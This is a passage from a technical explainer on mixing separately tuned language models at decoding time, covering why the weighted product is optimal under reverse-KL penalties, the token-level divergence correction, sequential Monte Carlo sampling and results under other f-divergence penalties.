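- The penalty is reverse KL. Its derivative contains a logarithm, which is what turns sums of rewards into products of probabilities. Other penalties lead to other formulas.
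- Each model is the exact optimum for its reward. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that PPO and similar methods optimise stand-ins for the KL-penalised objective. Training also searches only the distributions that one network can represent, while the proof searches all of them.
- The models have full support, meaning that each gives some probability to every response that the reference model can produce. A zero would hide that response's reward.
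- The mixing applies to whole responses. Token-level mixing only approximates the result.

*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that full support follows from the other conditions as long as rewards are finite. If a model gave a response zero probability, moving a tiny amount of probability to it would change the expected reward only in proportion to that amount, while the KL penalty would fall by more. The optimum therefore gives some probability to every response that has nonzero probability under the reference model. Giving probability to any other response would make the penalty infinite, so mixing can only reweight responses that the reference model could already produce.

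The third condition fails most often. Even then, the product of the imperfect models is exactly optimal for the weighted sum of their scores β log(π/π_ref), because each model is optimal for its own score. How far these scores are from the rewards that the developers intended remains an open question.

### Where the result came from

Control theorists used the same penalty before language-model researchers did. In *Compositionality of optimal control laws* (2009), Todorov studied controllers that incur a KL penalty for pushing a system away from its passive dynamics, meaning how it moves when left alone. The passive dynamics correspond to the reference model. He proved that the solutions to several such problems combine exactly into the solution to a new one, but his rule produces a weighted average of the controllers, not a product.

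Todorov combines the objectives differently, by adding the exponentials of the rewards (in his terms, of negative costs) and taking the logarithm of the total. This gives a "soft maximum" that is high if any one reward is high. In the three-response example, the combined reward is log(½exp(r₁) + ½exp(r₂)), and the best model for it gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.532, 0.255 and 0.213. That is an average of models 1 and 2 with weights of 0.37 and 0.63. The weights are unequal because model 2's reward is easier to obtain from this reference model. When Todorov combined controllers for two reaching targets in this way, the simulated arm went to one or the other depending on where it started.

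*Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues, 2018) describes Todorov's rule as an "or" and the sum of rewards as an "and". An average of models can therefore be optimal too, but for a user who would accept either a helpful response or a harmless one. A weighted sum favours responses that are both, though a large gain on one can still make up for a loss on the other.

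Haarnoja and colleagues trained one controller to stack Lego blocks with a robot arm and another to avoid an obstacle, then averaged their Q-functions, which predict the future reward of each action. Their objective rewards randomness, which is equivalent to a KL penalty against a reference that gives every action the same probability. In ten trials with the obstacle, the combined controller stacked the blocks every time. The stacking controller alone succeeded in 30 per cent of trials, and the avoidance controller never did. Hunt, Barreto and colleagues point out in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) that averaging Q-functions in this way multiplies the two controllers' action probabilities.

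Korbak and colleagues set out the single-reward formula for language models in 2022 and traced it to earlier work that treats control as a form of inference. In 2024, Liu and colleagues extended it to several rewards, and Shi and colleagues proved it for a wider family of penalties and made it the basis of MOD. The formula for a weighted product existed before 2024, but applying it to separately tuned language models and letting users set the weights was new.

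In robotics, Haarnoja et al. and Hunt et al. found that the product is generally not optimal when a robot takes many actions in a row, because it relies on the robot being able to earn the best future reward on every objective at once. The theorem for language models avoids this problem by treating a whole response as a single action.

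## Does mixing token by token give the same result as mixing whole responses?

Mixing token by token gives the same result as mixing whole responses only in special cases. The theorem treats a whole response as one choice and normalises once over every possible response. Real systems combine the models' next-token distributions and normalise again at every token, which leaves out a factor that depends on how much the models will disagree later in the response. This omission changed the results almost completely in one small test, but in several other tests token-level mixtures behaved much like models retrained for the same balance of objectives.

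### The missing factor

Let s be the prompt and the text so far, and let t be a candidate for the next token. Under the sequence-level mixture, the probability of t is the total probability of all the responses that begin with s and then t. Each of these consists of s, t and some continuation c, so each model's probability for it has three parts:

πᵢ(s, t, c) = πᵢ(s) × πᵢ(t | s) × πᵢ(c | s, t)

Raising each part to the model's weight, multiplying across models and summing over continuations gives

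P(t | s) ∝ [π₁(t | s)^w₁ × … × π_M(t | s)^w_M] × D(s, t)

D(s, t) = Σ π₁(c | s, t)^w₁ × … × π_M(c | s, t)^w_M

where the sum runs over all continuations c. The models' probabilities for s drop out because they are the same for every candidate token. Token-level mixing uses only the part in square brackets. The other factor, D, is the divergence correction.

Nobody can compute D directly for a real model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ continuations of just 20 tokens. This is why Shi and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues, switch to a token-by-token rule.

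### An example with two steps

Suppose two equally weighted models each assign a probability of 0.5 to a and 0.5 to b as the first token. After a, the first model assigns 0.9 to x and 0.1 to y, and the second does the reverse. After b, the two models' predictions are identical.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Square root of product | Exact mixture | Token-level mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
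| a, then x | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| a, then y | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5 |

The models assign the same probabilities to the first token, so token-level mixing gives "a" a probability of 0.5. The exact mixture gives it only 0.375. The correction factor is √(0.9 × 0.1) + √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.6 after "a" and 1 after "b", so their weights are 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the exact probability of "a" is 0.3 / 0.8.

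The token a should get less probability because responses that start with it have a lower average reward. Suppose that β is 1 and that the reference model gives a and b 0.5 each, and x and y 0.5 each after a. The first model's reward is then ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59, for "a, then x" and ln(0.1/0.5), or −1.61, for "a, then y". The second model's rewards for these two responses are swapped, and both models' rewards are zero after b. Any response that starts with a therefore has a reward of 0.59 on one objective and −1.61 on the other, for an average of −0.51. Starting with b is better, but the first-token probabilities do not reflect this.

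In this case the token-level mixture is identical to the untuned reference model. Its expected reward minus the KL penalty is −0.255, compared with −0.223 for the exact mixture.

### How disagreement shrinks the correction

When the weights are non-negative and sum to one, a weighted geometric mean is never larger than the weighted average of the same numbers. The weighted averages of the models' probabilities add up to one over all continuations, so D is at most 1. It equals 1 only if all the models with positive weight give each continuation the same probability.

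For two models with weights w and 1 − w, −log D equals (1 − w) times the Rényi divergence of order w between their distributions over continuations. The Rényi divergences are a family of measures that approach KL divergence as the order approaches 1. In the example, the divergence of order ½ is about 1.02. Half of that is 0.51, which is how much the average reward falls after a.

The correction also shrinks as one model gets more of the weight. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the correction factor after a is 0.66, and the exact probability of a rises to 0.397. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the factor is 0.85 and the probability is 0.459.

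A small D does not by itself cause error, because only differences in D between candidate tokens affect the result. If the models disagreed as much after b as after a, both corrections would be 0.6 and would cancel, so token-level mixing would be exact at the first token.

The correction can also be broken down token by token. At every step, the weighted products of the models' next-token probabilities add up to some total z, which is at most 1. Token-level mixing divides by z and then discards it. For a complete response of n tokens,

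token-level probability = weighted product of whole-response probabilities / (z₁ × … × zₙ)

The exact mixture therefore multiplies each response's token-level probability by all of the discarded totals and renormalises once. Small disagreements compound over a long response. Over 200 tokens, totals of 0.99 at each token multiply to 0.13, while totals of 0.98 multiply to 0.018, so slightly more disagreement makes a response more than seven times less likely relative to its token-level probability. The end token has no continuation, so its correction is always 1, and the exact mixture tends to stop sooner than the token-level one wherever the models would go on disagreeing.

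The correction measures the logarithmic pool's failure to commute with marginalisation. Averaging does commute, but averaging next-token distributions with fixed weights doesn't reproduce an average over whole responses. To do that, the software must multiply each model's weight, after the first token, by the probability that the model gave to the text so far. The software already has the information for this adjustment, whereas the correction for a product also depends on possible continuations of the text.

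### The same error in robot control

Roboticists met this problem first, when they added the Q-functions, or action values, of two controllers. Adding them assumes that both controllers can collect their best future reward at once. Hunt and colleagues call this assumption compositional optimism, because the sum is never lower than what a single controller can achieve on the combined task and is often higher.

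They proved that the true action values for the combined task equal the weighted sum minus a term C. If each action has a certain outcome and future rewards count in full, C satisfies

C(s, a) = −α log Σ π₁(a′ | s′)^w × π₂(a′ | s′)^(1−w) × exp(−C(s′, a′)/α)

Here s′ is the situation that follows action a, the sum runs over the next actions a′, and α corresponds to β. Starting from C = 0, applying the equation once measures the controllers' disagreement one step ahead. Each further pass extends the measurement by one step, and the passes continue until C stops changing. Appending a given token to a given text always produces the same new text, so for language models exp(−C/α) is the divergence correction D.

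To show the effect, Hunt and colleagues built tasks with two objectives. Each objective gives a reward of 1 at its own spot, with both spots in the same area, while a third spot elsewhere gives 0.75 on both objectives. With equal weights, the shared spot is best because its combined reward is 0.75, compared with 0.5 at either of the other spots. Each controller has learned only its own objective, so it heads for the area with the separate spots, and so does the product of the two controllers. With the correction, the combined controller went to the shared spot in an eight-by-eight grid. The corrected controllers also did better than the uncorrected product with a simulated point mass, a robot arm, a jumping ball and a walking "ant". The uncorrected product did well in another grid task, where one objective rewarded moving left and the other moving up, because the two aims were compatible.

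The correction restores the optimum in principle, but a developer has to train a network to predict it. Hunt and colleagues did this for any weighting of two controllers, and they warn that it gets harder with more controllers. They also tried learning C only at equal weights and multiplying it by 4w(1 − w) for other weights. This shortcut worked almost as well on every control task they report except the point mass. In the two-step example, it gives a correction of 0.651 at weights of 0.7 and 0.3, against a true value of 0.659. For language models, any such network requires more training, which mixing was supposed to avoid.

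### Looking for one response instead of a distribution

Shi and colleagues avoid computing the normalising sum, Z, by looking for the single response with the highest weighted product instead of a distribution over responses. Z is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect which product is highest. Their reward-threshold guarantee covers this highest-product response.

They still have to find that response among all possible responses, so they build it greedily, one token at a time. They state that this reduces performance only slightly, but greedy search can miss the response with the highest product overall.

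Suppose both models in the two-step example gave *a* a probability of 0.6 and *b* a probability of 0.4, and *b* had only one continuation. A greedy search would choose *a* and finish with a product of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, although the response starting with *b* has a product of 0.4. The full algorithm in the paper's appendix is a beam search, which keeps the K best partial responses at each step. With K = 2, it would keep both *a* and *b* and so find the better response. When K is limited, the search can still drop the best response before its advantage appears.

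Greedy search has this flaw even with a single model. Sampling token by token from a single model, however, reproduces its distribution over whole responses exactly, and mixing loses this property. Shi and colleagues list as a limitation that token-level decoding from a distribution over whole responses may reduce performance. They suggest energy-based methods, which score and revise complete responses, as a likely remedy.

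### Physicists who are also authors

Chan and colleagues measured the gap with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They gave it two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and looked for completions that suited both. They generated 200 completions with a beam search guided by the token-level product. They scored each one by its token-level probability and by the product of its two whole-string probabilities, then compared both scores with the probability GPT-2 gave the same completion after "My favorite physicist and author is".

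The whole-string scores had a correlation of 0.958 with this explicit joint prompt, while the token-level scores had a correlation of 0.090, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Token-level mixing gave too much probability to completions such as "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". The word "a" is likely after either prompt, so it scores well at the first step regardless of what follows.

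The result shows how large the gap can be, but three features of the test probably make it larger than a developer should expect from MOD:

- The test multiplies the two prompts' probabilities without weights that sum to one. With exponents of one, the correction falls below 1 even when the models agree completely. If both models give 100 continuations a probability of 0.01 each, a plain product has a correction of 0.01, while an equally weighted product has a correction of 1. A plain product therefore penalises open-ended beginnings like "a" much more heavily.
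- The search selected completions with high token-level scores. Narrowing the range of a score in this way tends to lower its correlation with anything else.
- Two prompts about different professions lead to very different names. Two models tuned from one reference model may be much closer to each other.

### Sampling from the exact mixture

Sequential Monte Carlo approximates the exact mixture by writing several responses in parallel and keeping track of the totals that token-level mixing discards. Each partial response is called a particle. The version that Chan and colleagues use works as follows when the models share a vocabulary:

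1. Start M particles with no text, each with a weight of 1. These weights are separate from the preference weights.
2. For each particle, compute the weighted product of the models' next-token probabilities, note its total z, and draw a token from the normalised result.
3. Multiply the particle's weight by z, so that particles lose weight where the models disagree.
4. Check how unequal the weights have become. The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It equals M when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when one particle dominates.
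5. If the effective sample size falls below a chosen share of M, draw M new particles from the current ones in proportion to their weights, allowing repeats, and give them all the same weight. This drops poor beginnings and copies good ones.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until every particle has ended, then draw a response in proportion to the final weights.

With ten particles in the two-step example, about five would start with a and five with b. Every first-step total is 1, so the weights don't change at the first step. At the second step, the weights of the particles that started with a are multiplied by 0.6 and the others by 1. The particles that started with a now have 3/8 of the total weight, which matches the exact value of 0.375. The effective sample size is 9.4 out of 10, so a threshold of 90 per cent would not trigger resampling.

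With one particle, the procedure is ordinary token-level mixing. As the number of particles, M, grows, it converges to the exact mixture. The speed of convergence depends on how much the exact mixture differs from token-level mixing, because the procedure can only select from responses that token-level mixing has already produced. Plain importance sampling weights finished responses without resampling. Chan and colleagues cite a result that the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the target and the sampling distribution.

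### Does better sampling give better answers?

Chan and colleagues tested this on three open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-4 14B. In the main experiments, each model answered the same question under two different prompts, and they combined the two distributions with equal weights and ten particles. They used 100 questions per task and repeated everything with five random seeds. Each cell below gives the expected accuracy of the better prompt on its own, then the expected accuracy of the product.

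| Task | Llama | Qwen | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 37.1 → 41.2 | 13.6 → 15.8 | 26.2 → 28.5 |
| Writing database queries | 36.9 → 41.9 | 54.5 → 56.2 | 36.4 → 35.7 |
| Writing JSON to a given format | 86.1 → 88.9 | 95.9 → 95.5 | 87.8 → 87.1 |
| School mathematics | 73.6 → 78.1 | 84.8 → 77.2 | 15.4 → 33.1 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.3 → 54.5 | 73.3 → 72.8 | 77.2 → 75.3 |

The product beat the better prompt in only eight of the fifteen cases. Chan and colleagues suggest that it helps when both prompts do moderately well on the same questions, and helps little when one prompt succeeds or both fail. Qwen's drop in mathematics fits this explanation, because its other prompt scored only 66.8.

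These figures don't separate the benefit of combining prompts from the benefit of sampling more exactly, but a direct comparison does. When Phi sorted words, the token-level product scored 26.2, no higher than the better prompt alone, and sequential Monte Carlo raised this to 28.5. The confidence intervals (24.6–27.8 and 27.4–29.6) overlap slightly. More generally, the product's accuracy tended to rise over the first few particles and stay level from about ten.

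Chan and colleagues also estimated how close their samples were to the exact mixture and compared this with accuracy on each question. Closer samples mostly went with higher accuracy for the product of the models, but for averages the link was weak and mostly negative. Better sampling cannot be expected to improve accuracy for averages, because the accuracy of an exact average equals the mean accuracy of its models.

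Most of the benefit seems to come from the particle weights rather than resampling. In a test that took the smaller of the two probabilities instead of their product, switching resampling off changed accuracy by less than one point. A developer could therefore get much of the improvement by generating ten full responses with token-level mixing, recording the totals, and choosing among the responses by weight. This still takes far more computation than generating one response.

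None of these experiments combined models tuned for different rewards, and every task had a right answer. They did not test whether exact sampling would better balance helpfulness and harmlessness in open-ended conversation.

### Mixtures that behave like retrained models

Liu and colleagues found much less cause for concern. Their method, decoding-time realignment (DeRa), mixes one tuned model with its reference model, using weights of λ and 1 − λ. The exact mixture corresponds to a penalty of β/λ, so they could train a model with that penalty and compare it with DeRa.

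In the summarising task with a reward for length, they tuned Google's T5-small with β = 0.1. The mixtures and the retrained models earned similar rewards at each λ and produced similar distributions of summary lengths.

A harder test used T5-Large to summarise Reddit posts, with a reward model trained on human preferences. It covered λ values of 0.5, 0.67, 1, 2, 5 and 10, which correspond to penalties from 0.2 down to 0.01. For each value, the models summarised 1,000 posts, and a larger model, PaLM 2, chose between pairs of summaries. The mixtures and the retrained models had similar win rates against the reference model and against the original tuned model, even when λ was above 1. Their win rates also rose and fell together when the models were tuned with DPO instead of reinforcement learning.

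They also used mixing to choose a penalty for Zephyr-7B. The mixture at λ = 0.5 did nearly as well as the tuned model on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions that GPT-4 marks out of 10. They then retrained the model with the corresponding penalty of 0.2, double the original. As the mixture's result had suggested, the score fell only slightly, from 7.37 to 7.23.

Liu and colleagues also took pairs of summaries that people had compared and checked how often each model gave the preferred summary a higher average log-probability per token. By this measure, mixtures and retrained models were close at small λ, but the difference grew as λ increased. The correction helps to explain why, because when λ is above 1, the reference model has a negative weight and D is at least 1 instead of at most 1. The next table shows mixtures of model 1 from the two-step example and its reference model. The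 token-level probability of a is 0.5 in every row.

| λ | Correction after a | Exact probability of a |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.894 | 0.472 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1.64 | 0.621 |
| 5 | 9.45 | 0.904 |
| 10 | 179 | 0.994 |

Between 0 and 1, the error is small. At 10, the exact mixture nearly always starts with a, because "a, then x" has the highest reward and the penalty is now weak. Token-level mixing still starts with a only half the time, because it cannot account for a reward that depends on the second token.

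The agreement in win rates is useful evidence for anyone who wants a substitute for retraining that takes little compute, but it is weaker evidence that token-level mixing matches the exact mixture. The retrained models were also approximations, since training does not reach the exact optimum. Two models can also win equally often while giving quite different probabilities to individual responses, and the GPT-2 test compared those probabilities. Finally, Liu and colleagues mixed a model with its own reference, which involves only one reward. Two models tuned for conflicting rewards can shift probabilities in opposite directions from the reference, as in the two-step example, so their results are weaker evidence about mixing helpfulness with harmlessness than about adjusting the strength of either one.

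### When the correction is small

With ordinary weights, token-level mixing gives nearly the same result as mixing whole responses if the models mostly agree, if one model has nearly all the weight, or if the models' later disagreement is about the same whichever token comes next. The correction matters less near the end of a response, where the models have little left to disagree about. It matters most at tokens that commit the response to a course on which the models disagree.

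The first word of an answer to a risky question may be such a token. In the lock-opening example, the 70/30 token-level mixture gave "Sure" 0.453, "Well" 0.410 and "Sorry" 0.137. After "Sure", the helpful model might list the steps while the harmless one backtracks. After "Sorry", both might refuse in similar words. With invented corrections of 0.2 for "Sure", 0.5 for "Well" and 0.9 for "Sorry", the exact probabilities would be 0.216, 0.489 and 0.294. Token-level mixing would then start with "Sorry" less than half as often as it should under the 70/30 preference. The error could also go the other way, for example if the helpful model often follows "Sorry" with "to hear you're locked out" and a list of steps.

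Developers can check this on their own prompts by generating a few dozen responses to a prompt, multiplying each response's totals z together and comparing the products. Token-level mixing already computes everything needed for these totals. If the products are nearly equal, the effective sample size will be close to the number of responses, and the correction is probably small for that prompt. If a handful of responses have most of the weight, the token-level mixture is far from the exact one. The check can miss a good response that token-level mixing almost never writes, so nearly equal products are less conclusive than very unequal ones.

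## What changes when the models were trained with a penalty other than reverse KL?

The weighted product is the right way to combine models only if each was tuned with a reverse KL penalty. Other penalties require different formulas, and for some penalties no formula works.

Developers try other penalties mainly to get more varied responses or to limit reward hacking. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) extends DPO to a family of penalties, under the name f-DPO, and tests it by tuning the open model Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data. Reverse KL gave the highest alignment accuracy, 67.2 per cent, and the least varied responses. Forward KL, which swaps the two models inside the divergence, gave the most varied responses but an accuracy of only 54.3 per cent. To limit reward hacking, *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) adds a chi-squared term to the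 KL penalty. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites that work as evidence that KL alone does not make training robust enough.

### The general rule

These penalties are all f-divergences, which compare two distributions through the ratio of their probabilities. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0,

D_f(P || Q) = Σ Q(y) × f(P(y)/Q(y))

In tuning, P is the tuned model and Q is the reference model. Choosing f(x) = x log x gives the reverse KL penalty, and f(x) = −log x gives forward KL.

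Putting D_f into the training objective and setting the derivative to zero gives, for any response to which the best model assigns some probability,

r(y) = β f′(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + a constant

where f′ is the slope of f. If f′ has an inverse, the models again reveal their rewards. Shi and colleagues weight these recovered rewards, add them up and convert the sum back into a model:

π_w(y) = π_ref(y) × g(w₁ f′(π₁(y)/π_ref(y)) + … + w_M f′(π_M(y)/π_ref(y)) − c)

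Here g is the inverse of f′, and c is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one.

For reverse KL, f′(x) = log x + 1 and g(s) = exp(s − 1). The weighted sum inside g is 1 plus the logarithm of the product of the ratios, each raised to its weight. Applying g removes the 1 and the logarithm, leaving the product times e^(−c). Multiplying by π_ref cancels the reference model, because the weights add up to one, and gives the familiar weighted product.

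Under reverse KL, g is an exponential, so subtracting the constant c inside g only divides the result by a constant, which rescaling the probabilities at the end accounts for. No other penalty in the family allows this, because only an exponential turns subtraction into division.

| Penalty | f(x) | f′(x) | Optimal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | x log x | log x + 1 | e^(−c) × Π πᵢ^wᵢ |
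| Jensen–Shannon | x log x − (x + 1) log((x + 1)/2) | log(2x/(1 + x)) | π_ref / (e^c × Π (1 + π_ref/πᵢ)^wᵢ − 1) |
| α-divergence | (x^(1−α) − (1 − α)x − α)/(α(α − 1)) | (1 − x^(−α))/α | π_ref / (Σ wᵢ(π_ref/πᵢ)^α + αc)^(1/α) |
| Forward KL | −log x | −1/x | π_ref / (Σ wᵢ π_ref/πᵢ + c) |

The symbol Π means a product over the models. The Jensen–Shannon divergence adds the KL divergences from each of the two distributions to their midpoint. The α-divergences, with α between 0 and 1, run from reverse KL at one end to forward KL at the other. (This α is one minus the α in the earlier formula for generalised means, which solve a different problem but look much the same.)

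### When only one model dislikes a response

Suppose two models have equal weight. One gives a response the same probability as the reference model does, and the other gives it either a hundredth of that probability or a hundred times it. The table shows the mixture's probability as a multiple of the reference probability, before c adjusts it.

| Penalty | Other model at 1/100 | Other model at 100 |
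|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.020 | 2.0 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.033 | 3.3 |
| α = 0.3 | 0.048 | 4.8 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.076 | 2.4 |
| Reverse KL | 0.10 | 10 |
| KL plus chi-squared | 0.14 | 49 |

Forward KL gives the strictest veto to a model that assigns a response low probability. Its rule averages reciprocals, so the mixture can never give the response more than twice that model's probability, however high the other model's probability is. The α-divergences raise that limit to 4 times at α = 0.5 and about 10 times at α = 0.3. Jensen–Shannon treats low probabilities much as reverse KL does, but it discounts high ones almost as heavily as forward KL does.

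The last row uses the penalty from *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, for which f′(x) = x + log x. With this penalty, the rule hardly discounts high probability ratios. The chi-squared term penalizes these ratios so heavily that a model would make a response a hundred times more likely only for a very large reward, and the rule counts that reward in full.

A developer who wants a safety model to have a firm veto might therefore prefer forward KL. But the veto would be just as firm when the safety model gives a token low probability because of a gap in its training rather than because the token is unsafe.

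### Penalties that erase the rewards

For every penalty in these tables, the slope of f falls to minus infinity as the ratio approaches zero, so the best model never gives a response zero probability, as with reverse KL. Shi and colleagues call such an f a barrier function, which formally requires that zero lie outside the domain of f′.

Two well-known penalties fail this test. Chi-squared, with f(x) = (x − 1)², has slope −2 at zero, and total variation, with f(x) = ½|x − 1|, has slope −½. Under either penalty, the best model can give a response a probability of exactly zero, and that zero doesn't show whether the response was slightly too bad or terrible.

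An example with four responses, adapted from the construction in Shi and colleagues' proof with simpler numbers, shows the damage. The penalty is chi-squared with β = 1, and the reference model gives each response a probability of ¼.

| Response | First reward | Second reward | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | −20 | 0 |
| B | −20 | 20 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If one response has all the probability, its ratio is 4, where the slope of f is 6. The other responses have a ratio of zero, where the slope is −2. The difference is 8, so a model puts all the probability on its highest-scoring response if that response leads every other by at least 8 points. Model 1 therefore always answers A, and model 2 always answers B.

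Swapping the rewards of C and D leaves both models unchanged, so a mixing rule that depends only on the models, the reference and the weights must give the same result in both cases. In the original case, always answering C scores 7, which is 10 points minus a penalty of 3. The most such a rule can guarantee across both cases is 4, by choosing C and D equally often.

With a reverse KL penalty and the same rewards, model 1 would still almost always answer A, but both models would make C about 22,000 times as likely as D. Their equally weighted product would answer C 99.99 per cent of the time.

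Shi and colleagues' theorem generalizes this to any f that is not a barrier function. For any rule for combining two or more models, with four or more possible responses, and any number C, however large, there are rewards for which the rule falls short of some other model by at least C, both in reward and in reward minus penalty. The last step of their proof assumes that the rule always gives one fixed response, which need not be true, but making the rewards larger fixes the proof.

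This result is about the worst case. If the rewards are mild enough that no response's probability reaches zero, chi-squared does have a mixing rule. Its f′ is a straight line, so the general formula reduces to the weighted average of the models' probabilities, with c = 0, and this arithmetic mixture is exactly optimal.

With a total variation penalty, a response whose reward is less than β below the best one keeps its reference probability, so its reward can't be recovered from the trained model's probabilities, even though the response's probability is not zero.

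Adding a KL term to the chi-squared penalty makes it pass the test, according to Wu and colleagues. The combined penalty's inverse is the Lambert W function of e^s, which standard software can compute.

### Dropping the constant

With a short list of responses, a program can easily find c by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it, because the total probability falls as c rises. A language model has far too many possible responses for this. Shi and colleagues therefore drop c and look for the response with the highest remaining score, as they do with the product. Their guarantee about reward thresholds still holds for smooth, strongly convex barrier functions, but the scores are no longer proportional to the optimal probabilities.

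The three-response example from the proof of the theorem shows how much this matters. Its two models were (0.143, 0.343, 0.514) and (0.763, 0.203, 0.034), and the reference was (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Suppose each penalty in turn had produced these same two models. The table compares the exact equal-weight mixture with the shortcut, which sets c to zero and rescales.

| Penalty | Exact: A, B, C | Shortcut: A, B, C |
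|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.455, 0.364, 0.182 | 0.455, 0.364, 0.182 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.433, 0.428, 0.139 | 0.449, 0.403, 0.148 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.427, 0.449, 0.124 | 0.446, 0.416, 0.138 |
| Forward KL | 0.350, 0.570, 0.080 | 0.430, 0.456, 0.114 |

For forward KL, the averages of π_ref/πᵢ are 2.078 for A, 1.175 for B and 3.144 for C. The exact rule adds c = −0.649 to each before dividing. This shrinks B's denominator by more than half but C's by only a fifth, so B gains the most. The shortcut errs this way for every penalty here except reverse KL, giving too little probability to the response with the best weighted reward.

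At α = 0.5, the exact mixture favours B, but the error makes the shortcut favour A, whose average reward is about half a point lower when β = 1. Greedy decoding doesn't avoid this problem, because it looks for the response with the highest score and the shortcut's scores are in the wrong order.

If these models were trained with a forward-KL penalty, the plain weighted product is the wrong formula and does worse than the shortcut. Reward minus penalty is −1.82 for the exact mixture, −1.85 for the shortcut, −1.95 for the product and −2.02 for the untuned reference model. The shortcut keeps about 84 per cent of the possible gain over the reference model, and the product keeps only a third.

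*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that a model tuned with one f-divergence is also optimal under another for a transformed reward. By the same reasoning, a forward-KL model with reward r is a reverse-KL model with reward −β log(λ − r), where λ is a constant for that prompt. The logarithm compresses bad scores. With λ = 0 and β = 1, model 1's reward for A goes from −3.5 to −1.25. The product is exactly optimal for the sum of these compressed rewards, so it gives A too much probability.

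### Why the next-token probabilities are not enough

With the weighted product, software can ignore how probable each model found the text so far. With the other rules it can't. Write s for the text so far and t for a candidate token. The forward-KL score, without c, is

1 / (w₁/(π₁(s) π₁(t | s)) + … + w_M/(π_M(s) π_M(t | s)))

Each model's weight is in effect divided by the probability the model gave to the text so far. The models that gave the text the lowest probability therefore have the most influence on the next token.

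Suppose two equally weighted models are choosing between u and v as the next token. They give u probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, and v probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6. Using only these numbers, the forward-KL rule scores u at 0.53 and v at 0.30, so it picks u. But if the first model gave the text so far a probability of 0.01 and the second gave it 0.001, the effective weights are 1/11 and 10/11. The scores become 0.42 for u and 0.51 for v, so the rule picks v.

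Over a few hundred tokens, the two models' probabilities for the text can differ by many powers of ten, and one model may then have nearly all the control. An α-divergence reduces this imbalance by raising the text's probability to the power α before dividing. Averaging whole responses has the opposite tendency, since the model that assigned the text the higher probability gets more control.

Keeping the running totals takes little computation, because the software only adds up log-probabilities. Jensen–Shannon takes more, because the reference model does not cancel from its rule and the developer has to run that model as well. The rule also loses precision when all the models strongly favour a response, because it then subtracts 1 from a number barely above 1. To avoid precision problems, Shi and colleagues' code instead combines Jensen–Shannon models with the plain weighted product, on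 the grounds that Jensen–Shannon and reverse KL are similar penalties. In the table of likes and dislikes, the two are close for dislikes (0.076 against 0.10) but not for likes (2.4 against 10).

### The 2024 tests

Shi and colleagues tested reverse KL, Jensen–Shannon, and α-divergence penalties with α = 0.3 and α = 0.5, but not forward KL. The reference model was Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. For each penalty, they used f-DPO to tune two models on 10,000 comparisons from BeaverTails, a dataset in which annotators judged separately which response was better and which was safer. f-DPO was a sensible choice over PPO because Wang and colleagues had found PPO unstable when a forward-KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty was part of the reward.

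They mixed each pair at a range of weights and had reward models score the responses to 200 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness. Under all four penalties, mixing generally gave better trade-offs than parameter merging. They could compare mixing with retraining only for reverse KL, where the retrained models did slightly better.

In a second experiment, with exact figures, Shi and colleagues tuned three models from Mistral-7B on HelpSteer, a dataset with ratings for several qualities. They tuned one model each for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity, and stopped early to test how well mixing works with models that are not optimal. The next table shows the average score across the three qualities, which were weighted equally.

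| Penalty | Mixed | Merged | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 51.4 | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 51.4 | 49.1 | 50.6 |
| α = 0.3 | 48.6 | 45.3 | 49.5 |
| α = 0.5 | 48.9 | 42.1 | 49.5 |

Mixing beat merging every time, but it beat the best single model only for reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon, the two penalties for which the code used the weighted product. With the α rules, the best single model did better than mixing. The margins are all under one point, on 200 prompts, so they may not be reliable. If they are real, the missing constant, the early stopping, or both could explain them, but the experiment can't separate the two causes. The α models were also mostly weaker to begin with, which fits the lower accuracies that Wang and colleagues measured.

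So the evidence that MOD works beyond reverse KL covers only two α-divergences. The Jensen–Shannon results instead show that the ordinary product can tolerate models trained with a somewhat different penalty, which may be more useful in practice.

### Later work

Nobody seems to have followed up these tests by mixing language models tuned separately with other penalties. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) maximises one objective while keeping the others above set levels, but still trains with a KL penalty. Wu and colleagues cover the whole family of barrier penalties, though for learning a single reward.

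The most closely related work, *A Unified Density Operator View of Flow Control and Merging* (2026), combines several flow models rather than language models. Flow models generate data by gradually transforming noise. The method allows a free choice of divergence, but it trains one new model from the originals and then discards them, so the user has no weights to adjust afterwards.

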